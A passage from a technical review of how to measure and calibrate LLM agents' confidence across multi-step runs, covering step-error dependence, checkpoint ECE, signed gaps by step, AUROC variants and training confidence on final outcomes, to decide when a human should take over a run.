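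The measured dependence is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.159, and it was the only clear result among four tests. The questions were also independent by design, so this experiment can't show how strongly errors are linked when each step builds on the last.

### Dependence in a simulated household

ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, provides those links, because each action changes what the agent can do next. Lin and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B 512 times on 134 games, with at most 50 steps per run. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and in eventual success. The simulator includes an expert planner that works out the remaining steps to the goal from any position. A step counted as right if it did not lengthen this plan.

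By step 20, the product of the true step accuracies was 0.490, but the share of runs with no wrong step so far was 0.622. At step 50, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low in both cases, as positive dependence predicts. The agent's stated step confidences were also lower than its step accuracy throughout, which would push a product of stated confidences down further. (Its forecasts for the whole run, by contrast, were too high late in the run.)

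Some of the dependence between errors comes from differences in difficulty between games. A hard game causes errors at many steps, so the errors are correlated even if none leads to another. The agent played each game about four times, so the researchers could also measure the coupling within games. It was 0.035, compared with 0.079 when they pooled all games. Much of the gap between 0.490 and 0.622 may therefore come from difficulty, which a good confidence score could take into account from the start.

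The coupling also depends on what counts as a correct step. The table shows the coupling within games for the original agent and for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| A step counts as right if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining plan gets no longer | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The simulator allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The remaining plan gets shorter | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Only the 0.021 is compatible with zero. About 96% of steps count as right under the first definition, so there is little variation to measure. Under the third definition, the coupling is more than ten times as strong for both models, although the agents' actions are the same.

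### Repaired mistakes

The chain rule assumes that one wrong step ruins a run, but agents often repair their mistakes. Wang and colleagues show the effect of repair in a simple model where a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs an error, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60% have not failed. Multiplying the steps' chances of being error-free, which treats every error as fatal, gives 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 in both cases.

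In ALFWorld, the agent often repaired its first error but usually still failed. After the first wrong step, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in 60% of the affected Qwen runs, but only 10% of those runs went on to succeed. The success rate was 3% when the first error came early. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps the agent took to undo the damage, which used up its limit of 50. Harder games may also contribute, since they cause more errors and are more likely to end in failure for other reasons. The agent's average confidence in the first wrong step was 0.86, so it gave little warning of the error.

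A run can also fail without a wrong step. Successful runs ended early, so nearly all the runs that reached step 50 had failed. Yet 27% of the runs that reached step 50 had no wrong step, because a step is wrong only if it makes the remaining plan longer, and an agent can search empty cupboards until it reaches the limit without doing that. Multiplying step accuracies underestimates task success when agents repair their mistakes and overestimates it when they take harmless but useless steps.

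### The choice of step label

Outside a simulator, people have to judge which steps are right. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. Between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark. On one tool-use benchmark, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were helpful.

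The annotators followed a rule that once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects it. If a ten-step run has an uncorrected mistake at step 3 and all later steps depend on it, eight steps count as wrong and step accuracy is 20%. If the annotators judged each step on its own, they might mark only step 3 wrong, and accuracy would be 90%. Because the rule links errors by definition, a correlation between step errors measured with these labels would partly reflect the rule.

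Comparing agents by step accuracy can even favour the worse one. The smallest of the five models Fan and colleagues compared had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make many more mistakes.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to forecast the final outcome at every step. It avoids step labels because long tasks can have many valid solutions, so several actions may be right at the same point.

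### The label "success is still possible"

Another option is to call a step right exactly when the run can still succeed after it. A repairable mistake then counts as right, and a step that looks correct but makes failure unavoidable counts as wrong. A run succeeds if and only if all its steps are right by this definition, so the objection about repairs no longer applies.

Lin and colleagues point out that this changes the second coin example. On heads, step 1 achieves its own goal but guarantees that step 2 fails, so step 1 now counts as wrong. No run can succeed, so a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. They conclude that the new label removes the problem of combining step confidences.

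That conclusion goes too far, because the first coin example is unaffected. Success is still possible after both steps if the coin lands heads, and after neither if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is therefore calibrated for each step, but the product is 0.25 and half the runs succeed. The same problem arises if step 1 ruins 10% of runs and step 2 ruins 10% of the rest. The chance that success is still possible is 0.90 after step 1 and 0.81 after step 2. The 0.81 is already the run's success rate, so multiplying it by 0.90 counts the step 1 failures twice and gives 0.73. The correct product uses the chance that success is still possible after step 2 given that it was possible after step 1, which gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

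Nobody can observe this label during the run, because whether success is still possible depends on every way the run could continue. Estimating the label is as hard as the run-level problem it was meant to simplify. An evaluator could restart the agent many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds, but this estimates how likely this agent is to succeed, which may be very low even when success is still possible. It also requires a test environment, since restarting the agent in real use could send the same email or payment again.

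### Scores for the whole run

Simple alternatives to the product also make assumptions. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tried the last, the average and the lowest step confidence as the score for a run. For a standard agent in ALFWorld, these had run-level ECEs of 0.306, 0.286 and 0.255. The lowest confidence did best, but for ten calibrated steps with 0.90 confidence each, it gives 0.90 however the errors are correlated. That is correct only if all the errors fall in the same runs. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.35.

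The product of step confidences also shrinks with every step, so it may mostly measure a run's length. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in ALFWorld tests, products of random numbers detected failed runs about as well as products of real step confidences.

An operator with labelled runs can instead fit a score to the runs' outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with a logistic regression on 48 features of a run's token probabilities, such as how they change from step to step. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with a version of this score that keeps only the most useful features.

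| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, fitted | AUROC, stated | AUROC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The fitted score was far better calibrated on the hardest questions but was only slightly better at ranking runs there, so a gate with a tuned threshold would gain little from it. The score also uses features from the entire run, so a shop could use it to hold back a final payment but not a message sent to the customer earlier in the run.

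## How should an agent's confidence be scored over the course of a run?

The refund agent can state after each step how likely it is to settle the whole request correctly. To test these forecasts, an evaluator chooses checkpoints in the run and compares the forecast at each one with the final outcome. If the agent states 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at three checkpoints and the run succeeds, the evaluator records the pairs (0.5, 1), (0.7, 1) and (0.9, 1), where 1 means success. The success doesn't make the 0.5 forecast a mistake, because a calibrated agent succeeds in half of the runs where it states 0.5.

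Checkpoint scoring needs only one label per run, so it avoids disagreements over what counts as a correct step. The evaluator should fix the checkpoints without looking at the forecasts, for example by using every step. A working gate removes runs before they reach the later checkpoints. If it hands over every run with a forecast below 0.6 at step 2, the evaluator can't see how the agent would have finished those runs. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend switching the gate off during the evaluation or correcting for the missing runs.

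### Checkpoint ECE

Lin and colleagues pool the pairs from all runs and checkpoints, sort them into bins by forecast, and compute

checkpoint ECE = Σₖ (mₖ ÷ m) × |successₖ − confₖ|

Here m is the total number of checkpoints, mₖ is the number in bin k, confₖ is the mean forecast in that bin, and successₖ is the share of that bin's checkpoints that come from successful runs. The formula works for any forecast the operator can compute during a run, including a fitted score like the one from Zhang and colleagues if it uses only the steps completed so far.

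When every checkpoint has equal weight, a run with 50 checkpoints counts 50 times as much as a run with one. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a version of the score that gives every run the same total weight. This version describes the average run, while the first describes the average forecast.

Pooling checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose the refund agent states a confidence of 0.60 in every run, both after step 2 and after step 6. All 1,000 runs reach the checkpoint after step 2, but only 250 reach the one after step 6.

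| Checkpoint | Runs | Forecast | Successful runs | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 700 | 70% | −0.10 |
| After step 6 | 250 | 0.60 | 50 | 20% | +0.40 |
| Pooled | 1,250 | 0.60 | 750 | 60% | 0 |

The checkpoint ECE is zero because slight underconfidence in many early forecasts cancels severe overconfidence in fewer late ones. Yet a gate that accepts any run with a forecast of at least 0.60 after step 6 would accept all 250 remaining runs, and 200 of them would fail. The success rate drops between the checkpoints because most of the runs that finish in between succeed, so an agent has to lower its forecast as a run continues to stay calibrated.

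### Signed gaps by step

Lin and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real agent. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent had at most six steps per question, and at each step it could search for an article or submit an answer. It also stated, at every step, the probability that its final answer would be right. The runs produced 954 checkpoints, and 65.7% of the runs succeeded.

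The checkpoint ECE was 0.125, or 0.147 when every run is weighted equally. The table breaks the result down by step. The last column gives the signed gap after recalibration with isotonic regression, which Lin and colleagues always fitted on different runs from the ones they scored.

| Step | Runs | Successful runs | Success rate | Mean forecast | Signed gap | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
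| 1 | 300 | 197 | 65.7% | 0.490 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 197 | 65.9% | 0.634 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 174 | 68.0% | 0.842 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 19 | 34.5% | 0.624 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 8 | 27.6% | 0.559 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 0.453 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end. These errors nearly cancel when averaged over all 954 checkpoints, leaving a signed gap of about +0.01, so a pooled signed gap would have obscured the problem even more than the checkpoint ECE did.

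The gap grew for two reasons. Over the first three steps, the success rate hardly changed, but the mean forecast rose from 0.49 to 0.84. After step 3, most of the successful runs had finished, and the success rate among the rest fell by half, but the agent didn't lower its forecasts enough to match.

Recalibration cut the checkpoint ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, close to a perfect score of 0, but it made the overconfidence at step 6 worse. It applies the same adjustment to a forecast of 0.5 whether the agent makes it at step 1 or step 6, and the first three steps largely determine that adjustment because they contain about 90% of the checkpoints. Recalibration raised the mean forecast by 0.09 at both steps, which helped at step 1, where the forecasts were too low, but not at step 6, where they were already too high.

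An operator could fit a separate adjustment for late steps, or one that uses both the forecast and the step number. But few runs are long. Only 15 reached step 6 and 2 of those succeeded, so the true success rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. To recalibrate late forecasts, the operator has to collect many more runs than the pooled result would suggest.

### Separating drift from noise

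Another way to prevent cancellation is to compute ECE separately at each step and report the highest value. With the same bins, this worst-step ECE is never lower than the pooled ECE. But small samples inflate ECE, and picking the highest of several noisy values inflates it further. A high worst-step ECE therefore does not by itself show that calibration changes during the run.

Lin and colleagues estimated how much of the difference noise could explain. They ran 20,000 simulations of a forecast that was calibrated at every step, with the same numbers of runs and checkpoints as in the experiment. The worst-step ECE was typically 2.2 times the pooled ECE, and the ratio was between 1.1 and 5.0 in 95% of simulations. The real agent's worst-step ECE was 0.289, which is 2.3 times its pooled ECE and well within that range. After recalibration the ratio was 9.3, which a calibrated forecast would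 reach in only about 1 in 1,000 simulations.

This test detected the problem in the recalibrated forecasts but missed it in the original ones, partly because Lin and colleagues left out steps with fewer than 30 checkpoints, where ECE is too noisy. This removed steps 5 and 6, which have the largest signed gaps.

The signed gap works with far fewer runs because random misses in opposite directions cancel out. At step 6, the mean forecast of 0.453 implies about 7 successes in 15 runs, but there were only 2. If all 15 forecasts had been 0.453 and calibrated, the chance of 2 or fewer successes would have been about 1%. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap and the number of runs for every step, including those with few runs. The signed gap can be zero at a step where high forecasts are overconfident and low ones are underconfident, so the operator should also report ECE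 for each step that has enough runs.

Forecasts from the same run share one outcome, so an evaluator who wants a confidence interval should repeatedly resample whole runs with replacement and recompute the result each time. If the agent attempted the same task several times, the evaluator should resample whole tasks instead. Using this method, Lin and colleagues found that the gap was 0.381 larger over steps 4 to 6 than over steps 1 and 2, with a 95% interval from 0.248 to 0.505. The difference was positive in all 5,000 resamples, so the drift is very unlikely to be due to chance.

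Any recalibration also needs refitting in each resample. For the recalibrated forecasts, the interval for checkpoint ECE was 0.018 to 0.076 without refitting and 0.017 to 0.133 with it. Whether runs or individual checkpoints were resampled mattered much less here, because the average run had only 3.2 steps. It matters more when runs are long.

### A baseline that knows only the step number

A forecast based only on the step number can still be informative. If 66% of past runs succeeded but only 13% of those that reached step 6 did, an operator can forecast 0.66 at step 1 and 0.13 at step 6. Lin and colleagues built such a baseline by fitting a logistic regression to the step number. The agent's own forecast should add information beyond this baseline.

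| Forecast on HotpotQA | Checkpoint ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated forecast | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated forecast, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Step number and final length | 0.097 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

The stated forecast ranked checkpoints slightly better than the step number but gave less accurate probabilities. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the experiment's twelve comparisons, so it is unclear whether the agent's forecast was any better than counting steps. The product of step confidences ranked checkpoints significantly better than the step number, despite the flaws described in the previous section.

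An even simpler baseline is a constant forecast. About 62.6% of the checkpoints came from successful runs, so always forecasting 0.626 gives a Brier score of 0.626 × 0.374 = 0.234. The agent's stated forecast scored worse, and recalibration made it only slightly better.

More labels would improve the calibration of these forecasts but not their ranking. Recalibrating on 25 labelled runs lowered the checkpoint ECE in about three quarters of resamples, and using 200 runs lowered it in almost all of them. The step-number baseline's AUROC stayed near 0.56 however many runs Lin and colleagues used to fit it.

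They then gave the same 300 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model from Google. It was more accurate than the Qwen model, with a success rate of 71.7%, but worse calibrated, with a checkpoint ECE of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, with a signed gap of +0.245 at early checkpoints and +0.608 at late ones. The late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints and has a 95% interval of 0.333 to 0.843, so the late overconfidence is much more certain than its size.

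Gemini's forecasts still ranked checkpoints significantly better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495. The step number carried almost no information because Gemini's runs were short, averaging 2.7 steps, and similar in length. An operator who looked only at calibration would have preferred the weaker model's forecasts, but would have missed Gemini's overconfidence by looking only at ranking.

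### Why the final length must not be used

The forecast in the last row of the HotpotQA table has the best Brier score and AUROC, but no operator could use it during a run because it depends on the total number of steps, which is unknown until the run ends.

A run's final length also reveals much about its outcome. Of the 201 HotpotQA runs that ended after exactly three steps, 77.1% succeeded. Of the 15 that reached the six-step limit, only 13.3% succeeded, and many of the 15 never submitted an answer. A forecast that uses the final length at step 1 can therefore identify a six-step run as a probable failure from the start. In the ALFWorld household tasks, where most failed runs continue to the step limit, adding the final length to the baseline raised its AUROC by 0.217 for one agent and brought its Brier score close to zero for the other.

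The final length can also affect an evaluation less visibly, when the evaluator groups checkpoints by the fraction of the run completed. On HotpotQA, this grouping reverses the result for the start of the run. The agent was underconfident at step 1, but it looks overconfident in the first quarter. Only runs with at least four steps have a checkpoint in the first quarter, because the first step of a shorter run already completes at least a third of it. The first quarter therefore includes only the 55 longer runs, of which only 34.5% succeeded, and leaves out the other 245.

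The evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring progress as the step number or the fraction of a fixed budget used, such as 10 steps out of 50. Both are known while the agent is working.

### Forecasts over 50 steps

HotpotQA runs are short, so Lin and colleagues also scored forecasts from the ALFWorld runs described in the previous section. The agent based on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51.4% of 512 runs. Another, based on Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded in 31.7% of 416 runs. (The researchers discarded 96 further Llama runs because the simulator's planner took too long, which may have removed some unusual situations.)

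| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Signed gap, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| Checkpoint ECE, stated forecast | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| Checkpoint ECE, recalibrated | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Checkpoint ECE, step number only | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| AUROC, stated forecast | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC, recalibrated | 0.549 | 0.498 |
| AUROC, step number only | 0.755 | 0.768 |

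Both agents became much more overconfident in their forecasts for the whole run towards the end. Over the last ten steps, Qwen's forecast was 0.420 too high, while its confidence in individual steps was 0.311 too low. An operator therefore can't use the calibration of one kind of confidence as a guide to the other.

For a gate with one threshold for the whole run, the Llama agent's forecasts were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293 against 0.5 for random guessing. Reversing them would have raised the AUROC to 0.707, which is still below the 0.768 for the step number.

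The signed gaps suggest a reason. Over the first ten steps, the mean forecast can't have been much above 0.6, since fewer than a third of the runs succeeded. Over the last ten, it was at least 0.83, though almost all the runs that got that far were failing. The agent therefore gave its highest forecasts where success was least likely. This pattern could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the forecasts ranked the runs correctly at each step, and an AUROC computed over all checkpoints together can't show whether they did.

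Recalibration made the Llama forecasts almost perfectly calibrated but completely uninformative. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the forecasts, so its best fit gave nearly all of them the same value, about 0.11, which is the share of checkpoints that came from successful runs. This share is lower than the 31.7% success rate because failed runs lasted longer and supplied more checkpoints. A constant forecast of 0.11 has a Brier score of 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.098, the same as the recalibrated forecasts. An operator who compared only checkpoint ECE would still have ranked this forecast first.

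The step number achieves an AUROC of 0.768 only because late checkpoints mostly come from failing runs. It gives every run at step 10 the same forecast, so a gate can't use it to choose which of those runs to hand over. It is still a useful baseline, because a stated forecast that can't match it over the whole run may contain no information beyond elapsed time.

### Evidence from larger and newer agents

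Lin and colleagues' evidence on long runs comes entirely from two small open models. The late overconfidence they reported appeared in all four combinations of model and task, including the one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but early forecasts were too low for the two Qwen models and too high for the other two. Whether the agent's forecast ranked better than the step number also varied. Studies of larger models consistently find that overconfidence is common, but differ on how it changes during a run.

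In coding, two studies found opposite trends. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to forecast their success after every tool call on 500 software problems. All the Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had forecasts that ranked the problems significantly better after the run than at the first step.

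Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that forecasts fell as work progressed on 100 harder coding tasks. A separate agent, built on the same model, made the forecasts after reading the unfinished runs.

| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 0.67, 0.63, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
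| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.87, 0.80, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.58, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.5 went from overconfident to underconfident, so not every model is overconfident late in a run. But its lower forecasts did little to identify failures, because they fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, while its AUROC fell to nearly 0.5. With only 100 tasks, AUROC differences of this size could be due to chance.

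The trend in Kaddour and colleagues' study isn't directly comparable with the one in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Every run in Kaddour and colleagues' study supplies a forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, so the success rate is the same at all three points. When checkpoints are set by step number, successful runs drop out of the sample and the success rate falls. Their agents might therefore look more overconfident late in the run if the same forecasts were grouped by step. The two coding studies also differ in their tasks, their models and whether the working agent makes its own forecast, and any of these could explain why their trends differ.

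Larger open models have the same difficulty on long research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on hard questions that require extensive web searches. Halfway through, the mean stated confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. The ECE was 0.463 at that point and still 0.342 at the end. Ranking improved much more, but mostly in the last tenth of the run. The mean AUROC was 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then reached 0.85 at the last step.

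The halfway forecasts were almost worthless for deciding when a human should take over. Flagging every run with a confidence below 0.9 would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. The halfway point also depends on a run's final length, which an operator doesn't know while the run is in progress.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to changes of direction. On one benchmark, the agent gave up its current line of search at least once in 87% of runs, so its earlier confidence was about a path it didn't finish. In the five steps before the last such change, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. This suggests that changes of direction matter, but the later steps are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence. On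 command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often, the AUROC halfway through was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

The most recent models do better at ranking. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including two GPT-6.1 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 simulated household tasks. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work. During the run, each model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet and stated its confidence that the whole forecast was exactly right. The AUROC of that confidence was between 0.72 and 0.81, compared with 0.293 for the Llama agent.

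All eight models were generally overconfident. Even when they judged the outcome after the run had ended, their ECE was between 0.092 and 0.354. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple recalibration for each model, which lowered ECE in every case, but they did not fit it separately for each step.

These figures measure something slightly different from a forecast of success. A model that correctly predicts it will meet only two of three requirements counts as right, even though the task fails. The difference may be modest, because models left their forecast unchanged from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. The figures are also compared with chance, not with the step number, so elapsed time could account for some of the ranking.

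Below-chance ranking therefore looks like a weakness of one small model on one task, while overconfidence also occurs in much newer models. Training can reduce overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports that training a 7-billion-parameter agent on the final outcomes of its own runs cut its ECE in ALFWorld from 0.42 to below 0.12. But the direction and timing of the errors vary so much between models and tasks that an operator can't reuse a correction worked out for a published agent. The operator has to measure the signed gap at each step on their own agent's runs, and again after changing the model.

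## Does the score foresee failure, or only recognise hard and long tasks?

A run-level score can rank successful runs above failed ones for three unrelated reasons, each of which supports a different handoff decision. The task may be easy, the step number may predict the outcome, or this particular attempt may be going well.

If the refund agent states low confidence on disputed requests before it starts work, the shop can send those requests straight to a clerk. This avoids unnecessary agent work and half-finished requests, but the early score doesn't help the shop decide which of the remaining runs to interrupt.

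Step number alone can predict the outcome, as the previous section showed. The shop already knows the step number, so it could hand over every run that passes step 20 without a confidence score. A score can also rank runs well near the end just because their results are visible by then.

The agent sometimes fails on a request it normally settles, for instance by opening the wrong customer's order. To know which run to interrupt, the shop needs a score that detects such failures. The shop could then restart the agent instead of calling a clerk, though restarting would be pointless if the agent failed on that request every time.

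### Four ways to compute AUROC

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara separates these reasons by computing AUROC in four ways. Every step carries the confidence the agent stated there and the final outcome of its attempt. The four versions differ in which steps they compare:

- **Pooled** AUROC compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one.
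- **Between-task** AUROC makes the same comparisons after replacing each confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
- **Within-task** AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks.
- **Depth-matched** within-task AUROC compares attempts at the same task only at the same step.

Suppose the refund agent attempts each of two tasks twice in a test environment.

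| Task | Confidence after each step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple refund, attempt 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | Success |
| Simple refund, attempt 2 | 0.9, 0.8 | Success |
| Disputed refund, attempt 1 | 0.6, 0.5 | Success |
| Disputed refund, attempt 2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | Failure |

Six steps belong to successes and four to the failure, which makes 24 pairs. With ties counted as one half, the four values are:

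- pooled: 22 ÷ 24 = 0.92
- between tasks: (16 + 8 × ½) ÷ 24 = 0.83, because the 8 pairs from the disputed refund always tie
- within a task: 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, from the disputed refund alone, since the simple one never failed
- within a task at the same step: 0.50

The pooled value looks excellent even though the agent gives both attempts at the disputed refund the same confidence while both are running. No threshold could therefore stop the failing attempt at step 1 or 2 without also stopping the successful one. The within-task value exceeds 0.5 only because the agent lowers its confidence with every step and the failed attempt lasts longer. Ranking steps by step number alone would give the same within-task value, 0.75.

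### Training confidence on final outcomes

Hathidara used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to improve the forecasts of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states its confidence c that the run will succeed. The main reward for the forecast is

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a low Brier score earns a high reward.

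One set of experiments used recorded runs of the untrained agent in ALFWorld, text-adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). The table gives pooled AUROC on runs held out from training.

| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
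| Trained confidence, with step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy, before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token entropy, after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

Training improved the ranking everywhere, most of all in WebShop. The WebShop figure is the least certain because it depends on about 20 successes (95% interval 0.773 to 0.910). In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output ranked steps better than the trained confidence did.

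Hathidara subtracted the part of the confidence that step number and length could predict, and the remainder still ranked steps better than chance in all three environments. After the same subtraction, the untrained agent's confidence was near chance, at 0.479 to 0.534, so training added information beyond step number and length. But each game had only one recorded run, so these tests can't show whether that information was about the task or the particular attempt.

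The last two rows show a risk in building a gate on token probabilities, where low entropy over the possible next tokens counts as high confidence. Before training, this signal, which needs no extra output from the agent, ranked steps better than stated confidence in all three environments. Training then made the agent far more certain of its tokens in general, with mean entropy in ALFWorld falling from 0.145 to 0.025. In TextWorld and WebShop, the agent became most certain on steps of failing runs. An operator should therefore retest such a score after any further training, even if the agent has not got worse.

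The exact reward formula mattered little. In WebShop, six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, and none was clearly best. Training without a reward for the forecast gave 0.56.

### Tasks or attempts?

Hathidara also trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, six per task, and tested it on 128 new tasks. This training produced the drop in ECE mentioned earlier, from 0.42 to below 0.12, under all four versions of the reward and without reducing task success.

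Much of that drop came from learning the base rate. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts lasted so much longer that only about 5% of steps belonged to successes. Training lowered the agent's mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. A constant forecast equal to the share of successful steps would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the four trained agents' Brier scores. Over the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant forecast, with Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157 against about 0.15 to 0.16 for the constant.

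The AUROC variants show where the ranking improved.

| AUROC in live ALFWorld | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742 to 0.799 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
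| Within tasks at the same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

Over all steps, the step number alone scored at least 0.817, higher than every version of the agent. Over the first three steps, it did no better than chance, so it cannot explain the improvement there.

The clearest change came at the first step. In a separate check with random sampling switched off, the untrained agent forecast exactly 0.50 at that step on all 64 tasks. After training, the agent had learned to recognise from the start which tasks it would fail. All attempts at a task start from the same situation, and the first forecasts did not separate the successful attempts from the failed ones.

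Training did not clearly make the agent better at recognising failing attempts. On tasks with both successes and failures before and after training, within-task AUROC over the first three steps fell slightly for all four versions. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the main test, and no version passed it. But each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, so a modest improvement remains possible. The agent also had some of this ability before training, since its depth-matched AUROC of 0.633 (95% interval 0.565 to 0.715) was above the chance level of 0.5.

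Training lets an operator decide earlier which whole tasks a person should take over, but it does not improve the choice. If an operator keeps the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, the untrained agent succeeds in 36% of attempts and the trained ones in 35% to 36%. But the trained agent can rank tasks usefully before it receives any feedback, so a person could take over with nothing to undo.

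In this experiment, a gate could also have caught most failures by recognising the task alone. The untrained agent never solved 90 of the 128 tasks, always solved 18, and had mixed results on only 20. If every task had the same number of attempts, about 88% of all failures came from the 90 tasks it never solved, and a perfect ranking of tasks could have caught those failures at the start. Predicting whether a particular attempt will fail matters more for an agent whose results on the same task often vary.

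Two further live tests add little evidence. In TextWorld, Hathidara reports that training improved within-task ranking over the first three steps by 0.07, but the AUROC rose only from 0.476, slightly below chance, to 0.506, about chance. A control agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format reached 0.517. In live WebShop, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, too few to compare attempts at the same task.

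### Ranking within a run

Newer models forecast better, but the same question applies to them. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, whose household tests the previous section described, Yang and colleagues compared pooled AUROC with AUROC within individual runs. The within-run measure shows whether a model was more confident in its correct reports than in its incorrect ones from the same run. It compares moments within one attempt, whereas Hathidara's within-task measure compares different attempts. Yang and colleagues applied it to three kinds of report.

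| What the model reports | Pooled AUROC, eight models | Within-run AUROC, eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Which requirements are met now | 0.63 to 0.93 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Whether the last action made progress, changed nothing or undid something | 0.53 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Which requirements will be met at the end | 0.72 to 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

Most models' scores kept a useful ranking within runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the weakest, with 0.56 on current progress and 0.50, which is chance level, on the effect of its last action. A pooled score from such a model could still help choose tasks, but it would be a poor guide to whether an action had just failed.

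Task difficulty may explain much of the pooled result for final outcomes. The eight models' forecasts already had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 before the models took any action, and for five models the AUROC was lower during the run. The tasks ranged from simple gestures, such as waving, to chores with several parts, so some were visibly harder than others.

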